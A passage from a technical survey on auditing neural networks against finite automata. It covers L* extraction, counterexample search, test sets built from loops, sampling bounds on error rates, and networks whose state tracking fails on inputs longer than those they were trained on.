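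They also prove a result about probable agreement. Let C be the smaller of C₀ and C₁, and suppose that two transformers disagree on at most a fraction ε of all strings up to length K. If

K ≥ s(C + ln(1/ε) + √(ln²(1/ε) + 2C ln(1/ε))),

then they disagree on less than 3ε of all strings up to any greater length. With C = 10, two symbols and ε = 1%, K = 51 is enough. In any state that the automaton can still leave, the next random symbol changes the state with probability at least 1/s. By length K, most runs have therefore reached a state they can't leave. The result assumes that all strings are equally likely, which the inputs of a network in use seldom are.

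Positional encodings could change these results, but Henry and colleagues leave them to future work. They do extend C₀ to transformers in which some heads attend only to the last W positions, which multiplies the bound by about WL + 1. Their lemma requires equal scores, which is a stricter condition than equal verdicts. When they trained ordinary 32-bit transformers to test their predictions about learning, they compared only the signs of the scores because exact equality was unrealistic.

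### Controllers on an unbounded grid

The controllers that Papazov and colleagues extracted are finite machines that do no arithmetic, so rounding does not affect them. But they read and write on an unbounded grid, and no algorithm can take any two finite controllers of this kind and return a sufficient test length, meaning a length L such that if the two agree on all inputs up to length L, they agree on all inputs.

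To prove this, take any Turing machine M and let the input be a row of n marks. The first controller erases a mark, simulates one step of M on an empty part of the grid, and repeats this until no marks are left. It then writes 1 if M has halted and 0 otherwise. The second controller does the same but always writes 0. Both always stop, so we can compare them on any given input. Their outputs differ exactly when M halts within n steps. If an algorithm could compute L, we could run both controllers on up to L marks and find out whether M ever halts.

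Limiting the number of states doesn't help, since a test length computed from that number would also give an L for every pair. Even small controllers can differ only on very long inputs. One Turing machine with five states and two symbols runs for 47,176,870 steps on a blank tape before it halts, so the two controllers built from it agree on every row of marks shorter than that.

A checker can still decide whether two controllers respond alike to every possible sequence of symbols, because the controllers are finite-state transducers. Equivalence on the grid requires only that they respond alike to the sequences the grid can produce. The two controllers in the proof respond differently to some sequences, and no algorithm can decide in general whether the grid will ever produce one of them. The certificates for the extracted controllers therefore also need written proofs of which symbols can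 occur.

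## How are disagreements found when no proof is available?

When nobody can prove that a network is equivalent to an automaton, a checker can still search for strings on which they disagree. The simplest method is to try random strings. Better methods either build a second automaton from the network's outputs and look for strings where it differs from the network, or use the target automaton to choose strings likely to expose a fault.

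### Angluin's L* algorithm

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns a DFA for an unknown regular language using two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether a candidate automaton accepts exactly that language. If it doesn't, the answer includes a counterexample, which is a string that the automaton classifies incorrectly.

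L* records the answers in a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. The entry is 1 if the prefix followed by the suffix is in the language, and 0 otherwise. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, prefixes with different rows must lead to different states. The algorithm creates a state for each distinct row, then extends each state's prefix by each symbol in turn. If an extension has a new row, that row becomes a state too. Once no new rows appear, the table defines a candidate automaton.

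For example, suppose the unknown language is the one accepted by the faulty three-state parity machine, which first errs on 110. The table starts with only the empty suffix.

| Prefix | Empty suffix | Suffix 0, added later |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 |

The first column contains two different rows, so the candidate has two states; it is the parity automaton. An equivalence query then returns the counterexample 110, and L* adds the suffix 0. The prefix 11 now has a row different from the others, so it becomes a third state. After a few more membership queries, the candidate is the faulty machine. In total, L* needs membership queries on 11 strings and one counterexample.

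Every counterexample adds at least one state to the candidate, which never has more states than the minimal automaton. Learning a language whose minimal automaton has n states therefore takes at most n − 1 counterexamples. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) gives the running time as polynomial in the size of that automaton and the total length of the counterexamples.

The checker can easily answer a membership query by running the network on the string, but answering an equivalence query is the problem it is trying to solve. For the halving network in single precision, L* proposes the parity automaton after five membership queries. Another method then has to find a string of 150 1s to show that the network and the automaton disagree.

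In practice, the checker approximates equivalence queries by searching for a counterexample and accepting the candidate automaton if it finds none. Angluin suggested testing random strings, which limits the probability of error under the distribution that produced them. In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues instead use conformance tests based on the current candidate. Both approaches need only the network's outputs.

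### Comparing the candidate with the hidden states

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) also use the hidden states. They divide the space of hidden vectors into regions, starting with a single region, and explore the regions and the candidate automaton in parallel.

1. Pair the region that contains h₀ with the candidate's start state.
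2. For each newly reached region, take the first hidden vector found there. Compute the next vector for every symbol, and move the candidate along the same symbol.
3. If the network's output at a vector differs from the candidate's, return the string that led there as a counterexample.
4. If two strings u and v lead to the same region but to different candidate states, find a suffix z that separates those states. Run the network on uz and vz. If it disagrees with the candidate on either string, return that string as a counterexample.
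5. If the network agrees with the candidate on both, it also separates u from v, so the region is too coarse. Split it between the two hidden vectors and restart the exploration.
6. If the exploration ends without a conflict, accept the candidate.

Step 5 uses a support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary as far as possible from the vectors on either side. Each split normally adds just one region, which keeps the exploration small. Every counterexample is genuine, because the method runs the network on it before returning it. But Weiss and colleagues state that acceptance doesn't guarantee equivalence.

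The forgetful memory cell, which loses a stored 1 on the 38th hold, shows why the search can accept a wrong automaton. L* proposes the two-state target after trying strings of at most two symbols. The search finds that the starting value, −0.9, and the value after a set symbol, 0.983, belong to different states, so it splits the region roughly halfway between them. A hold takes 0.983 to 0.708, which is in the same region, so the search doesn't explore from 0.708. The other transitions agree too, so the search accepts the two-state automaton. It misses the error because it follows only one vector from each region, while a proof with regions would have to cover every vector.

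Because the first regions are so coarse, the method can stop far too early. Weiss and colleagues therefore make the first split much finer, dividing the space along up to ten dimensions, and test a few more strings before accepting a candidate. The extended version by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) measures the effect of these precautions on ten networks trained on random ten-state languages. Without them, the search found no counterexamples and accepted automata with 1.7 states on average, which agreed with the networks on only about 55% of test strings. With them, it used four counterexamples on average and returned ten-state automata that agreed on every test string.

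### Errors in networks with perfect test scores

Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, to recognise simple email addresses over an alphabet of 38 symbols. It classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. But the search found, in less than four seconds each, that the network accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which contains an @.

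These were three of the seven counterexamples the search found. On the other four, such as @@y.net, the network was right and the candidate automaton was wrong. A counterexample in L* shows only that the candidate differs from the network, so the checker still has to compare the network's output with the target's.

Weiss and colleagues also trained an LSTM and a GRU, a similar type of recurrent network, on strings of letters and balanced brackets. This language isn't regular, but a finite automaton can recognise it up to a fixed depth of nesting. Both networks classified all of the roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. For comparison, they ran L* with random sampling, which tried up to 1,000 strings of each length. Each search had a time limit of 400 seconds.

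| Network | Counterexamples from the region search | Counterexamples from random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Email LSTM | 7 | 0 |
| Brackets GRU | 10 | 2 |
| Brackets LSTM | 9 | 3 |

Most of the bracket counterexamples were balanced strings nested too deeply for the candidate to accept yet. But the ninth one for the GRU was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted, and random sampling missed it.

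Random sampling does badly here because the useful strings are rare. With 28 symbols, a random string of length 4 has about a 1 in 615,000 chance of being (()). Random sampling did much better on the Tomita grammars, a common benchmark of seven simple languages over {0, 1}. With up to 1,000 samples per query, it was enough to extract the correct automaton for all seven in about ten seconds each. The region search took less than a second.

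The region search has trouble with networks that have learned something complicated. L* treats every irregularity as part of the language, so the candidate keeps growing. For the email network, the last candidate had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training set was close to random. The search showed that the network was wrong but couldn't produce a useful description of what the network did.

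In *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud replace the support vector machine with a flat boundary halfway between the two conflicting vectors, which takes less computation. They tested the method on 27 regular languages with a limit of ten seconds per network. The test strings were all those up to length 15 for two-symbol alphabets and up to length 10 for three-symbol alphabets. On these strings, the extracted automata matched 25 of 27 LSTMs and 23 of 27 GRUs. One of the matched LSTMs had learned the wrong language, and half of the strings it accepted should have been rejected. The extracted automaton correctly reproduced these errors.

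Other methods extract an automaton without searching for counterexamples. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) build a tree from a sample of strings and merge nodes that have the same output and nearly parallel hidden vectors. This avoids equivalence queries, but any search for disagreements has to happen after extraction.

### Transformers that passed as parity automata

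*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) applies the region search to transformers, using the vector just before the output layer as the hidden state. A transformer can't compute the next vector from the current one and a symbol, so the method runs the transformer on the whole extended string. The result is a Moore machine, a DFA that can have more than two possible outputs.

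They trained one-layer transformers on 10,000 strings of length 32 for each of seven languages, with three runs per language, and tested them on strings of length 100. In 19 of the 21 runs, the method extracted exactly the target machine. They conclude that the method finds the right machine whenever the transformer has learned the language.

The method can return the correct automaton even when a network hasn't learned the language, as the parity results show. In two of three runs, it returned exactly the parity automaton in under a quarter of a second. But the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and near the end of the test strings they were right only 45.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The search accepted the parity automaton because the transformers agreed with it on the short strings explored.

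In other cases, the method did show that a network had learned the wrong language. Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on accepted strings of the language 1*, which contain no 0s, and the transformers didn't learn to reject strings with a 0. The extracted machines lacked the rejecting state and matched the transformers at every position of the test strings.

### Searching with a specification

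None of these searches needs a target automaton. If there is one, the checker can compare it exactly with each candidate, for example with the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, and run the network on any string on which they differ. If the network disagrees with the target, the checker has found an error. Otherwise the candidate is wrong, and the string goes back to L* as a counterexample.

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, use this idea to look for strings that a network accepts but a specification forbids. To find wrongly rejected strings, the checker can run the search again with the outputs reversed. If the candidate automaton satisfies the specification, they compare it with the network on random strings. They trained 30 LSTMs on random automata with up to 30 states and checked them against 138 specifications, allowing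 ten minutes for each check.

| Method | Specifications with an error found | Average time | Average counterexample length | Average membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 122 | 92 seconds | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract an automaton first, then check it | 30 | 444 seconds | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed search | 109 | 21 seconds | 11 | 28,318 |

Random sampling found errors in slightly more cases, but it was slower and its counterexamples were ten times as long. The networks only needed an accuracy above 95% on their training data, so many of them probably made frequent errors. Random sampling would be less successful on networks with rare errors.

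Short counterexamples also made it easier to find families of errors. One network wrongly accepted abcee, and in the extracted automaton the string abce led back to the state where it began. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated this loop up to 100 times before the final e, and the network was wrong every time. An automated version of this test found such a family for 81 of the 109 counterexamples.

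Software testers call the same approach black-box checking. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, evaluated it on 77 models of network protocols and industrial controllers. When they checked every candidate against the specification, finding a violation took 3.4% of the queries needed to learn the full model. On a subset of the models, it took 260 queries on average, compared with 1,498 tests for a standard testing method, which also missed about 30% of the violations. In one system with 3,966 states, candidates with about 29 states revealed violations of 5 of its 17 properties. These systems are finite machines, so the results may not hold for neural networks.

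Comparing candidates with the target helps less when the network is almost right. L* proposes the parity automaton after five queries on any network that handles the shortest strings correctly. The candidate is then identical to the target, so comparing them yields no new strings to test, and the checker has to choose strings in some other way.

### A test set that repeats loops

The target automaton can still guide the choice of test strings. On any string at least as long as its number of states, the automaton must visit some state twice, which forms a loop. The loop returns the automaton to exactly the same state, but the network's hidden vector may drift a little with each repetition. A test set can therefore include strings that lead the automaton to each state and repeat each short loop there many times. It can also use every transition at least once.

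Each test should also end with strings that distinguish the final state from the others. For example, the automaton for strings over {a, b} whose second-to-last symbol is a accepts both aa and ab, but they lead to different states. If a network confuses these states, its error appears only after another symbol. Parity doesn't need these endings because its two states, Even and Odd, have different outputs.

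For parity, we can use five families of strings, with n from 1 to 1,000.

| Strings | Correct output | Faults most likely to appear |
|---|---|---|
| n zeros | accept | A count of leading zeros |
| 1, then n zeros | reject | Losing a stored Odd |
| 11, then n zeros | accept | Losing a stored Even |
| n ones | accept if n is even | Errors that grow with each 1 |
| 10 repeated n times | accept if n is even | Errors when the symbols alternate |

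Together the families cover all four transitions. A recurrent network gives an output after every symbol, so each family takes one run, and the whole set takes 6,003 steps. This set follows a few paths much further than the W-method, which tries every short continuation from every state. We can measure what the set detects by trying it on the faulty parity machines and networks described so far.

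| Fault | Shortest string with an error | Found? |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed fault | 21 zeros | Yes |
| Chain of 19 accepting states | 11, then 19 zeros | Yes |
| Correct except on one string | One hundred 1s | Yes |
| Halving network, single precision | 150 1s | Yes |
| Halving network, double precision | 1,076 1s | No |
| Two-unit network with a slow counter | Any even-parity string of length 12,500 | No |
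| Wrong after one secret string of 21 symbols | The secret string | For 5 of 2,097,152 possible strings |

With n up to 20,000, the test set would also find the double-precision error and the slow counter, in 120,003 steps. But it would still detect only five of the secret strings, because its runs begin in only five different ways. The same approach exposes the forgetful memory cell if a test sets the cell and then repeats the hold symbol.

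Random strings tend to reveal different faults from patterned ones. A random string of 1,000 symbols would almost certainly reveal the fault in the single-precision halving network, but its chance of starting with 21 zeros is less than one in two million. A checker should therefore use both kinds of string, as Papazov and colleagues did when they tested their addition networks on random and repeated-digit numbers.

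A test set based on the target automaton may also miss states that exist only in the network. *DeepCruiser* (2018) proposes measuring how many regions of hidden vectors a set of tests visits and how many transitions between regions it exercises. Low coverage shows that some behaviour remains untested, but high coverage is weaker evidence that the testing was thorough, because two vectors in the same region can still lead to different outputs later.

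### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no disagreement doesn't prove equivalence. It is evidence only against faults that the search would probably have found, and which faults those are depends on when the search stops. Wickramasinghe and colleagues, for example, stop when the strings are more than five symbols longer than the last counterexample, when more than ten splits in a row have produced no counterexample, or when ten seconds have passed. These are sensible ways to save time, but a network's first error can easily lie beyond all three limits.

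When a search finds no disagreement, the extracted automaton agrees with the network on the strings that the search ran, but may differ on others, as the parity transformers did after about 17 symbols. A report of such a search should therefore state which strings the search ran, how long they were and why it stopped, and ideally which deliberately planted faults the same search could find.

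## Why can a network pass an exact audit and still disagree with the automaton in use?

A network that passes an audit with no errors can still give wrong outputs on strings outside the audit set. How much this matters depends on how often those strings occur in use.

Let S be the audit set, P the distribution of the inputs that the network meets in use, and D the set of distinguishing strings. If the network and the automaton agree on every string in S, then D lies entirely outside S. The error rate in use, P(D), therefore satisfies

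P(D) ≤ 1 − P(S),

where P(S) is the probability that an input in use belongs to the audit set. The audit alone can't give a better bound, because a network could be right on all of S and wrong on everything else.

### An audit of all strings up to length 10

Suppose the audit covers all binary strings up to length 10, and that a string in use has the same chance of ending at every point, including before its first symbol. If the mean length in use is μ, a string in use is longer than 10 symbols with probability (μ/(μ + 1))¹¹.

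| Mean length in use | Highest possible error rate after a perfect audit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

These are worst cases. If the target is parity and the symbols are random, a network that rejects every string longer than 10 symbols is wrong on only about half of those strings. If the mean length were 100, its error rate over all strings would be about 45%.

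A larger audit helps only if it adds strings that are common in use. Extending this audit to length 20 multiplies the number of strings by about 1,000, but if the mean length in use is 100, the bound falls only from 90% to 81%. If every input in use has more than 20 symbols, P(S) is 0 for both audits, and neither gives any bound.

### One fault under several distributions

The delayed-fault machine tracks parity correctly unless a string starts with 21 zeros, so it passes an exhaustive check up to length 20. If all inputs in use have 50 symbols, the inequality doesn't limit the error rate. The actual error rate is the probability that the first 21 symbols are all 0, which is p²¹ if each symbol is independently 0 with probability p.

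| Probability that a symbol is 0 | Error rate | Random strings needed to find the fault with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻²¹ | 3 × 10²¹ |
| 0.5 | 2⁻²¹, about 5 in 10 million | 6.3 million |
| 0.9 | 11% | 26 |
| 0.99 | 81% | 2 |

An error rate therefore depends on both the machine and the distribution of its inputs. Someone who tests this machine with fair coin flips could correctly report an error rate of 5 in 10 million. On a log in which nine out of ten symbols are 0, the error rate is about 230,000 times higher.

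### What random sampling adds

If a checker can draw strings from the distribution that the network will meet in use, a fairly small number of them gives a useful bound. Suppose the error rate is ε. Then N independent draws all miss the errors with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN). If ε is greater than ln(1/δ)/N, this probability is less than δ. So after N draws without a mismatch, the checker can say with confidence 1 − δ that

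P(D) ≤ ln(1/δ)/N.

If the network and the automaton agree on all N randomly drawn strings, the error rate is at most about 3/N at 95% confidence. 300 draws without a disagreement therefore bound it at 1%, and 3 million bound it at one in a million. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the strings or the number of states. Unlike an exhaustive check, sampling can never bring the bound down to 0, and the true error rate can exceed the bound if the sample is unlucky.

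The two methods can also be combined. If the checker has already run every string in S, it can take all its random draws from outside S, and the bound becomes (1 − P(S)) × ln(1/δ)/N. With a mean length of 3, the audit up to length 10 leaves 4% of inputs uncovered, so 300 draws from that 4% with no disagreements bound the error rate at 0.04%.

All of this assumes that the test strings and the inputs in use come from the same distribution. If the test strings come from a different distribution R, and no string is more than M times as likely in use as it is under R, then P(D) ≤ M × R(D). For strings of 50 symbols, with fair coin flips in testing and 90% zeros in use, the string of 50 zeros is 1.8⁵⁰ times as likely in use, so M is about 6 × 10¹². To guarantee an error rate of at most 1% in use, the checker would need about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ coin-flip strings, compared with 300 strings drawn from the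 distribution in use. If some inputs in use never occur in testing, for example because they are too long, no value of M works and the sample gives no information about them.

### Small errors on long inputs

A network has more chances to make a mistake on longer inputs. Suppose each symbol causes a mistaken state update with probability p, independently of the others. The network reads n symbols without a mistake with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When the task is parity, a second mistake cancels the first, so the final answer is wrong only after an odd number of mistakes, which has probability (1 − (1 − 2p)ⁿ)/2. The table uses a p of one in a million.

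| Symbols read | At least one wrong update | Wrong parity verdict at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 43% |
| 50,000,000 | practically 100% | 50% |

The addition controllers trained by Papazov and colleagues must get every step right, and adding two 5,000-digit numbers can take 50 million steps. To finish correctly with 95% probability, a controller could make at most about one error per billion steps. By the sampling bound, a checker would need about 2.9 billion independent steps without an error to establish that rate.

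Errors in a real network, however, are seldom independent. With reproducible arithmetic, the same string always gives the same result, and a drifting hidden state can produce correct outputs for a long time and then wrong ones at almost every step. In that case, a low error rate per step on short strings doesn't predict the error rate on long ones. For example, the forgetful memory cell makes no errors for 37 holds after a set symbol and always fails on the 38th.

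### Controllers that fail one digit past the training range

Papazov and colleagues built faulty controllers by hand for binary addition and multiplication that differ only slightly from the correct ones. The correct addition controller starts by moving right across the first number, staying in one state until it reaches the plus sign. The faulty one replaces this state with four states that count the digits, and it stops if it reads a fourth digit. Otherwise, it reaches the plus sign and continues exactly like the correct controller, which never returns to its first state.

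On 1111 + 1, the correct controller eventually leaves 10000 on the grid, while the faulty one stops at the fourth step with the input unchanged. The faulty controller would still pass an exhaustive audit of the training range, which covers all 196 pairs of the 14 non-empty binary strings of up to three digits. If, in use, the first number were equally likely to have any length from 1 to 5,000 digits, the controller would fail on 99.94% of inputs. The multiplication controller works the same way, with six extra states. It passes all 3,844 pairs of numbers with up to five digits and stops at the sixth digit of a longer first number.

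The trained networks could have learned faulty rules like these. A Softmax DFST with 15 hidden numbers can reproduce the faulty addition controller's choices in exact arithmetic, and one with 39 can do the same for multiplication. Papazov and colleagues trained six networks per task, all well above these sizes, with 22 or 33 hidden numbers for addition and 64 or 96 for multiplication. On each task, five of the six passed the longest tests, and these ten networks did not learn the faulty rules. Papazov and colleagues don't claim that the other two learned the rules they had constructed.

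One test with a four-digit number would expose the faulty addition controller. Other faults are much harder to find because they affect only a small fraction of the inputs at every length.

### Long carries in the Neural GPU

The Neural GPU, an early network for learning arithmetic, applies the same layers once for every symbol in the input. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015) reported that, when trained on 20-bit numbers, it learned a multiplication algorithm that generalised perfectly to the longest numbers tested, about 2,000 bits.

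In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) looked for inputs on which Neural GPUs fail. The networks they trained to add got every digit right on more than 99% of random inputs much longer than the training examples, but typically failed when a carry had to travel more than 20 places.

Random tests hardly ever include such a carry. It has to start where both numbers have a 1 and then pass through at least 20 places where exactly one of them does. With random 2,000-bit numbers, this happens in about one sum in 2,100, so a network that got every such sum wrong would still score 99.95%. Long carries can be common in ordinary use. Computers usually store −1 as a row of 1s, so adding a small positive number to a small negative one produces a carry through nearly the whole number whenever the result is 0 or more.

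Adding long carries to the training data moved the failures to longer carries. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry could exceed 20 places, and the trained networks usually handled carries of 20 places but not of 30.

Price and colleagues also trained a decimal addition network from 1,121 random starting points and measured the carry length at which each network's error rate passed 50%. That length was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the networks and at least 33 for 5.5%, with the best network reaching 112. Carries of more than 7 digits are so rare in random decimal sums that these groups would be hard to tell apart by ordinary testing. They estimated by rough extrapolation that finding a network that could carry across 1,000 digits would take 200 million attempts.

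Multiplication had similar gaps. One network was right on more than 99% of random pairs of 100-digit decimal numbers but made far more errors on highly regular ones. A network could multiply 2 by 2 correctly but get it wrong when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One trained network failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits padded with zeros in this way. These multiplications are easy for a person, but random 100-digit numbers almost never have so many leading zeros.

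### Rare errors on flip-flop strings

The Neural GPU's failures occurred on inputs much longer than its training data, but transformers can make similar errors at the training length. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to remember one bit. The inputs, called flip-flop strings, are sequences of instructions (write, read or ignore), each followed by a bit. After a read instruction, the network has to output the most recently written bit. A two-state automaton can store this bit, much like the memory cell with set, reset and hold symbols.

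Each training string had 256 instructions, about 80% of them "ignore". The transformers could look perfect on new strings from this distribution. Liu and colleagues then changed only the proportions, to 98% ignore instructions in one test and 10% in another. Every test string could also have occurred in training, but some kinds were now far more common. For example, the chance that the 100 instructions before a read late in the string contain no write is about 1 in 38,000 with the training proportions and 37% with 98% ignore instructions.

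The transformers made scattered errors in both tests. Error rates varied greatly between random starting points, and even within a single training run. Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers in all. Some changes to the architecture or training reduced errors by a factor of ten or more, but only training on the rare kinds of string came close to removing them. Even with that training, only 6 of 25 runs had no observed errors. Liu and colleagues counted errors over roughly 300,000 predictions, so by the sampling bound, a run with no observed errors could still have an error rate of about 1 in 100,000. That bound also assumes the predictions are independent.

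By contrast, a single-layer LSTM made no errors in any of 100 runs, after training on one-twentieth as many strings. Liu and colleagues add that recurrent networks might still fail on extremely long gaps, which are too long to fit in strings of 256 instructions.

### Good scores at length 60, different limits beyond it

A network's accuracy at the training length can be a poor guide to its accuracy on longer inputs. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, trained many kinds of recurrent network on state-tracking tasks with strings of up to 60 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The table gives the longest tested length at which the best two-layer network of each kind was still right at least 90% of the time. The last task is to track the order of three objects as they are repeatedly rearranged.

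| Network | Parity | Counting modulo 6 | Order of three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 60 | 60 | did not learn |
| Mamba-3 | 300 | 100 | 60 |
| Simple AUSSM | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Negative Mamba | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Token-gated RNN | 700 | 400 | 1,000 |
| tanh RNN | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

All but the last are affine networks. For a given symbol, an affine network multiplies the hidden vector by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. Chung and colleagues prove that such a network cannot both keep its states exactly and correct errors between them. Some strings, such as 11 for parity, return the automaton to whichever state it started in. Reading such a string changes the hidden vector from h to Ah + b. If the network keeps its states exactly, the string maps the vectors c and c′ for any two states to themselves, so c = Ac + b and c′ = Ac′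 + b. Subtracting gives A(c − c′) = c − c′, which means the matrix leaves the difference between the two states unchanged. An error that moves the hidden vector part of the way from c towards c′ therefore stays the same size, and later errors add to it.

Small, consistent errors at each step therefore add up in proportion to the string's length. If the vectors for two states are 1 apart and the error is 0.001 per symbol, the hidden vector reaches the midpoint after about 500 symbols. In a tanh network, the flat ends of the tanh curve can pull nearby vectors back together, as they do in the memory cell with a recurrent weight of 2. When Chung and colleagues disturbed the hidden vectors partway through a string, the tanh network removed the disturbance while keeping the states apart, and the affine networks did not.

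A checker can measure the network's hidden vectors as well as its outputs. Chung and colleagues divided the typical spread of hidden vectors within a state by the smallest distance between the centres of any two states, measuring both by their effect on the output layer. On the three-object task, the length at which this ratio passed 1/2 predicted the length at which accuracy failed. So even when a network passes an audit perfectly, a ratio that keeps rising with length is a warning that it may fail on longer inputs, as is a margin that shrinks with length.

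The controllers of Papazov and colleagues are also linear, but some ran correctly for 50 million steps. One possible reason is that the proof needs strings that keep all the states separate. If a symbol merges two states by sending both to the same next state, a linear network has to erase the difference between their vectors, along with any error in that direction. Symbols often merge states in arithmetic controllers but never do in parity.

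A network may also fail to learn a correct rule that it could represent. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) gives weights with which a two-layer diagonal state-space model tracks the order of three objects on strings of any length. Diagonal state-space models are affine networks that update each hidden number separately within a layer. None of the diagonal models trained on this task from an ordinary start, on strings of up to length 60, reached 90% accuracy at length 100 or beyond. When training started close to the known solution, the model did learn it and worked on strings at least four times as long as the training ones.

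*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) extends such tests to 64,000 updates, with models trained on 8 to 256. Its tasks resemble short programs that set constants, overwrite variables, add to variables or swap them. Transformers learned to handle constants at the training lengths, but those without positional encodings got worse as soon as the sequences got longer, and those with rotary encodings (a common way to represent positions) stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length. Gated DeltaNet was right up to 64,000 updates on every task except swapping. Two versions of it learned swapping perfectly at the training lengths, but one failed as soon as the sequences got longer. The other, whose updates can also reverse the sign of part of the state, stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length.

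The study also tested four commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna. They did well on constants and overwritten variables, but their accuracy on additions and swaps fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Some smaller pre-trained models scored almost perfectly on one description of a sequence but close to chance when the same sequence was described as changes to spreadsheet cells. We may therefore learn little from an audit in one format about how a network handles inputs in another, even if the automaton and the sequence of updates are identical.

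Better designs can extend the range. *PAR* (2026) studies looped models, which apply the same layers repeatedly. Its method rescales the state after each loop and trains the model on intermediate states as well as final answers. On a task that requires tracking swaps among five objects, the model reached 95.5% accuracy at 16 times the training length. Without the rescaling, training on intermediate states worked only slightly beyond the training lengths.

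### Does training favour the simple rule?

One could object that the delayed-fault machine is contrived. Gradient descent tends to find simple rules, and the parity automaton is by far the simplest machine that passes every test up to length 20. On this view, agreement on short strings is good evidence of agreement on long ones.

Several results support this. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, recurrent networks trained on parity strings up to length 10 merged their hidden states and then worked on strings up to length 10,000. The paper's theory includes no noise and no penalty on large weights, so in that theory the merging comes from gradient descent itself. Merrill and Tsilivis found a similar trend. When they kept training networks that had already learned six of the Tomita grammars, the automata they extracted tended to shrink. The ten larger networks that avoided the faulty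 arithmetic rules are also evidence, as are the tanh networks that generalized from length 60 to 1,000 on all three tasks.

The parity automaton and the delayed-fault machine both pass every test up to length 20, so passing the audit can't change the relative odds of the two. Those odds depend entirely on how often training produces each one.

The preference for simple machines would also have to be quite strong, because there are so many complicated ones. For each of the 2²¹ strings of 21 symbols, there is a machine with 21 extra states that goes wrong only on inputs starting with that string. Suppose each extra state makes training s times less likely to produce a particular machine. Together, these faulty machines are then (2/s)²¹ times as likely as the parity automaton. This ratio is about 1 in 2 million for s = 4 and 420 for s = 1.5. Most of these machines would seldom make an error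 on random inputs, so this matters more for a claim of equivalence than for an error rate. Some faults also need very few extra states. The faulty addition controller has only three more states than the correct one, so even with s = 4 it would be just 64 times less likely.

Counting states may be the wrong way to measure simplicity, as Papazov and colleagues point out. Training adjusts weights, and a rule with simple weights can still require a large automaton. The halving network needs little more than a single weight of −1/2, but in single precision its minimal automaton has 150 states. The forgetful memory cell has one hidden number, and its automaton has 39 states. A preference for simple weights doesn't prevent this kind of drift, because a network can drift without more complicated weights. This is probably the most serious weakness of the reply, since Chung and colleagues also found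 drift in trained affine networks.

A preference for simplicity can even lead a network to learn the wrong rule. If the target were the delayed-fault machine, training strings of up to 20 symbols would have the same labels as under parity. A network that learned parity, the simplest rule that fits, would be wrong on every string that starts with 21 zeros.

The answer also depends on training. The parity networks generalised only with enough data and small enough initial weights, and most of the 1,121 Neural GPUs learned to carry across only a few digits. Papazov and colleagues found that success varied with the training schedule and that more training did not always help.

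A checker who wants to rely on the reply can test it for the method at hand by training many networks the same way, keeping those that pass the short audit, and measuring how many still match the automaton on much longer and more varied strings. A few runs are not enough, because even if they were independent, five successes out of six would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 36% to almost 100%. The longer strings also form a finite audit set, so the coverage inequality still applies, with a larger S.

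## Does equal behaviour show that the network computes the way the automaton does?

Equal behaviour doesn't show this, because two networks can give the same output on every string and compute it differently. One network might flip a bit each time it reads a 1. Another might count the 1s and check at the end whether the total is even. In exact arithmetic both are equivalent to the parity automaton, but only the first works by moving between two states. A proof that the outputs match therefore doesn't establish that a network "has learned the automaton" if that phrase is meant to say that it works like the first network.

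### A map to the automaton's states always exists

If a deterministic recurrent network is equivalent to a minimal automaton, there is always a map that assigns each hidden vector to a state of the automaton and respects the transitions. The existence of such a map is therefore no more evidence about mechanism than the equivalence itself.

The map sends each reachable hidden vector to the state that the automaton reaches on the same string. If two strings lead to the same hidden vector, the network gives the same output for both after any continuation, so by the Myhill–Nerode theorem they also lead to the same state of the minimal automaton. The map respects transitions because adding a symbol to the string moves both machines one step.

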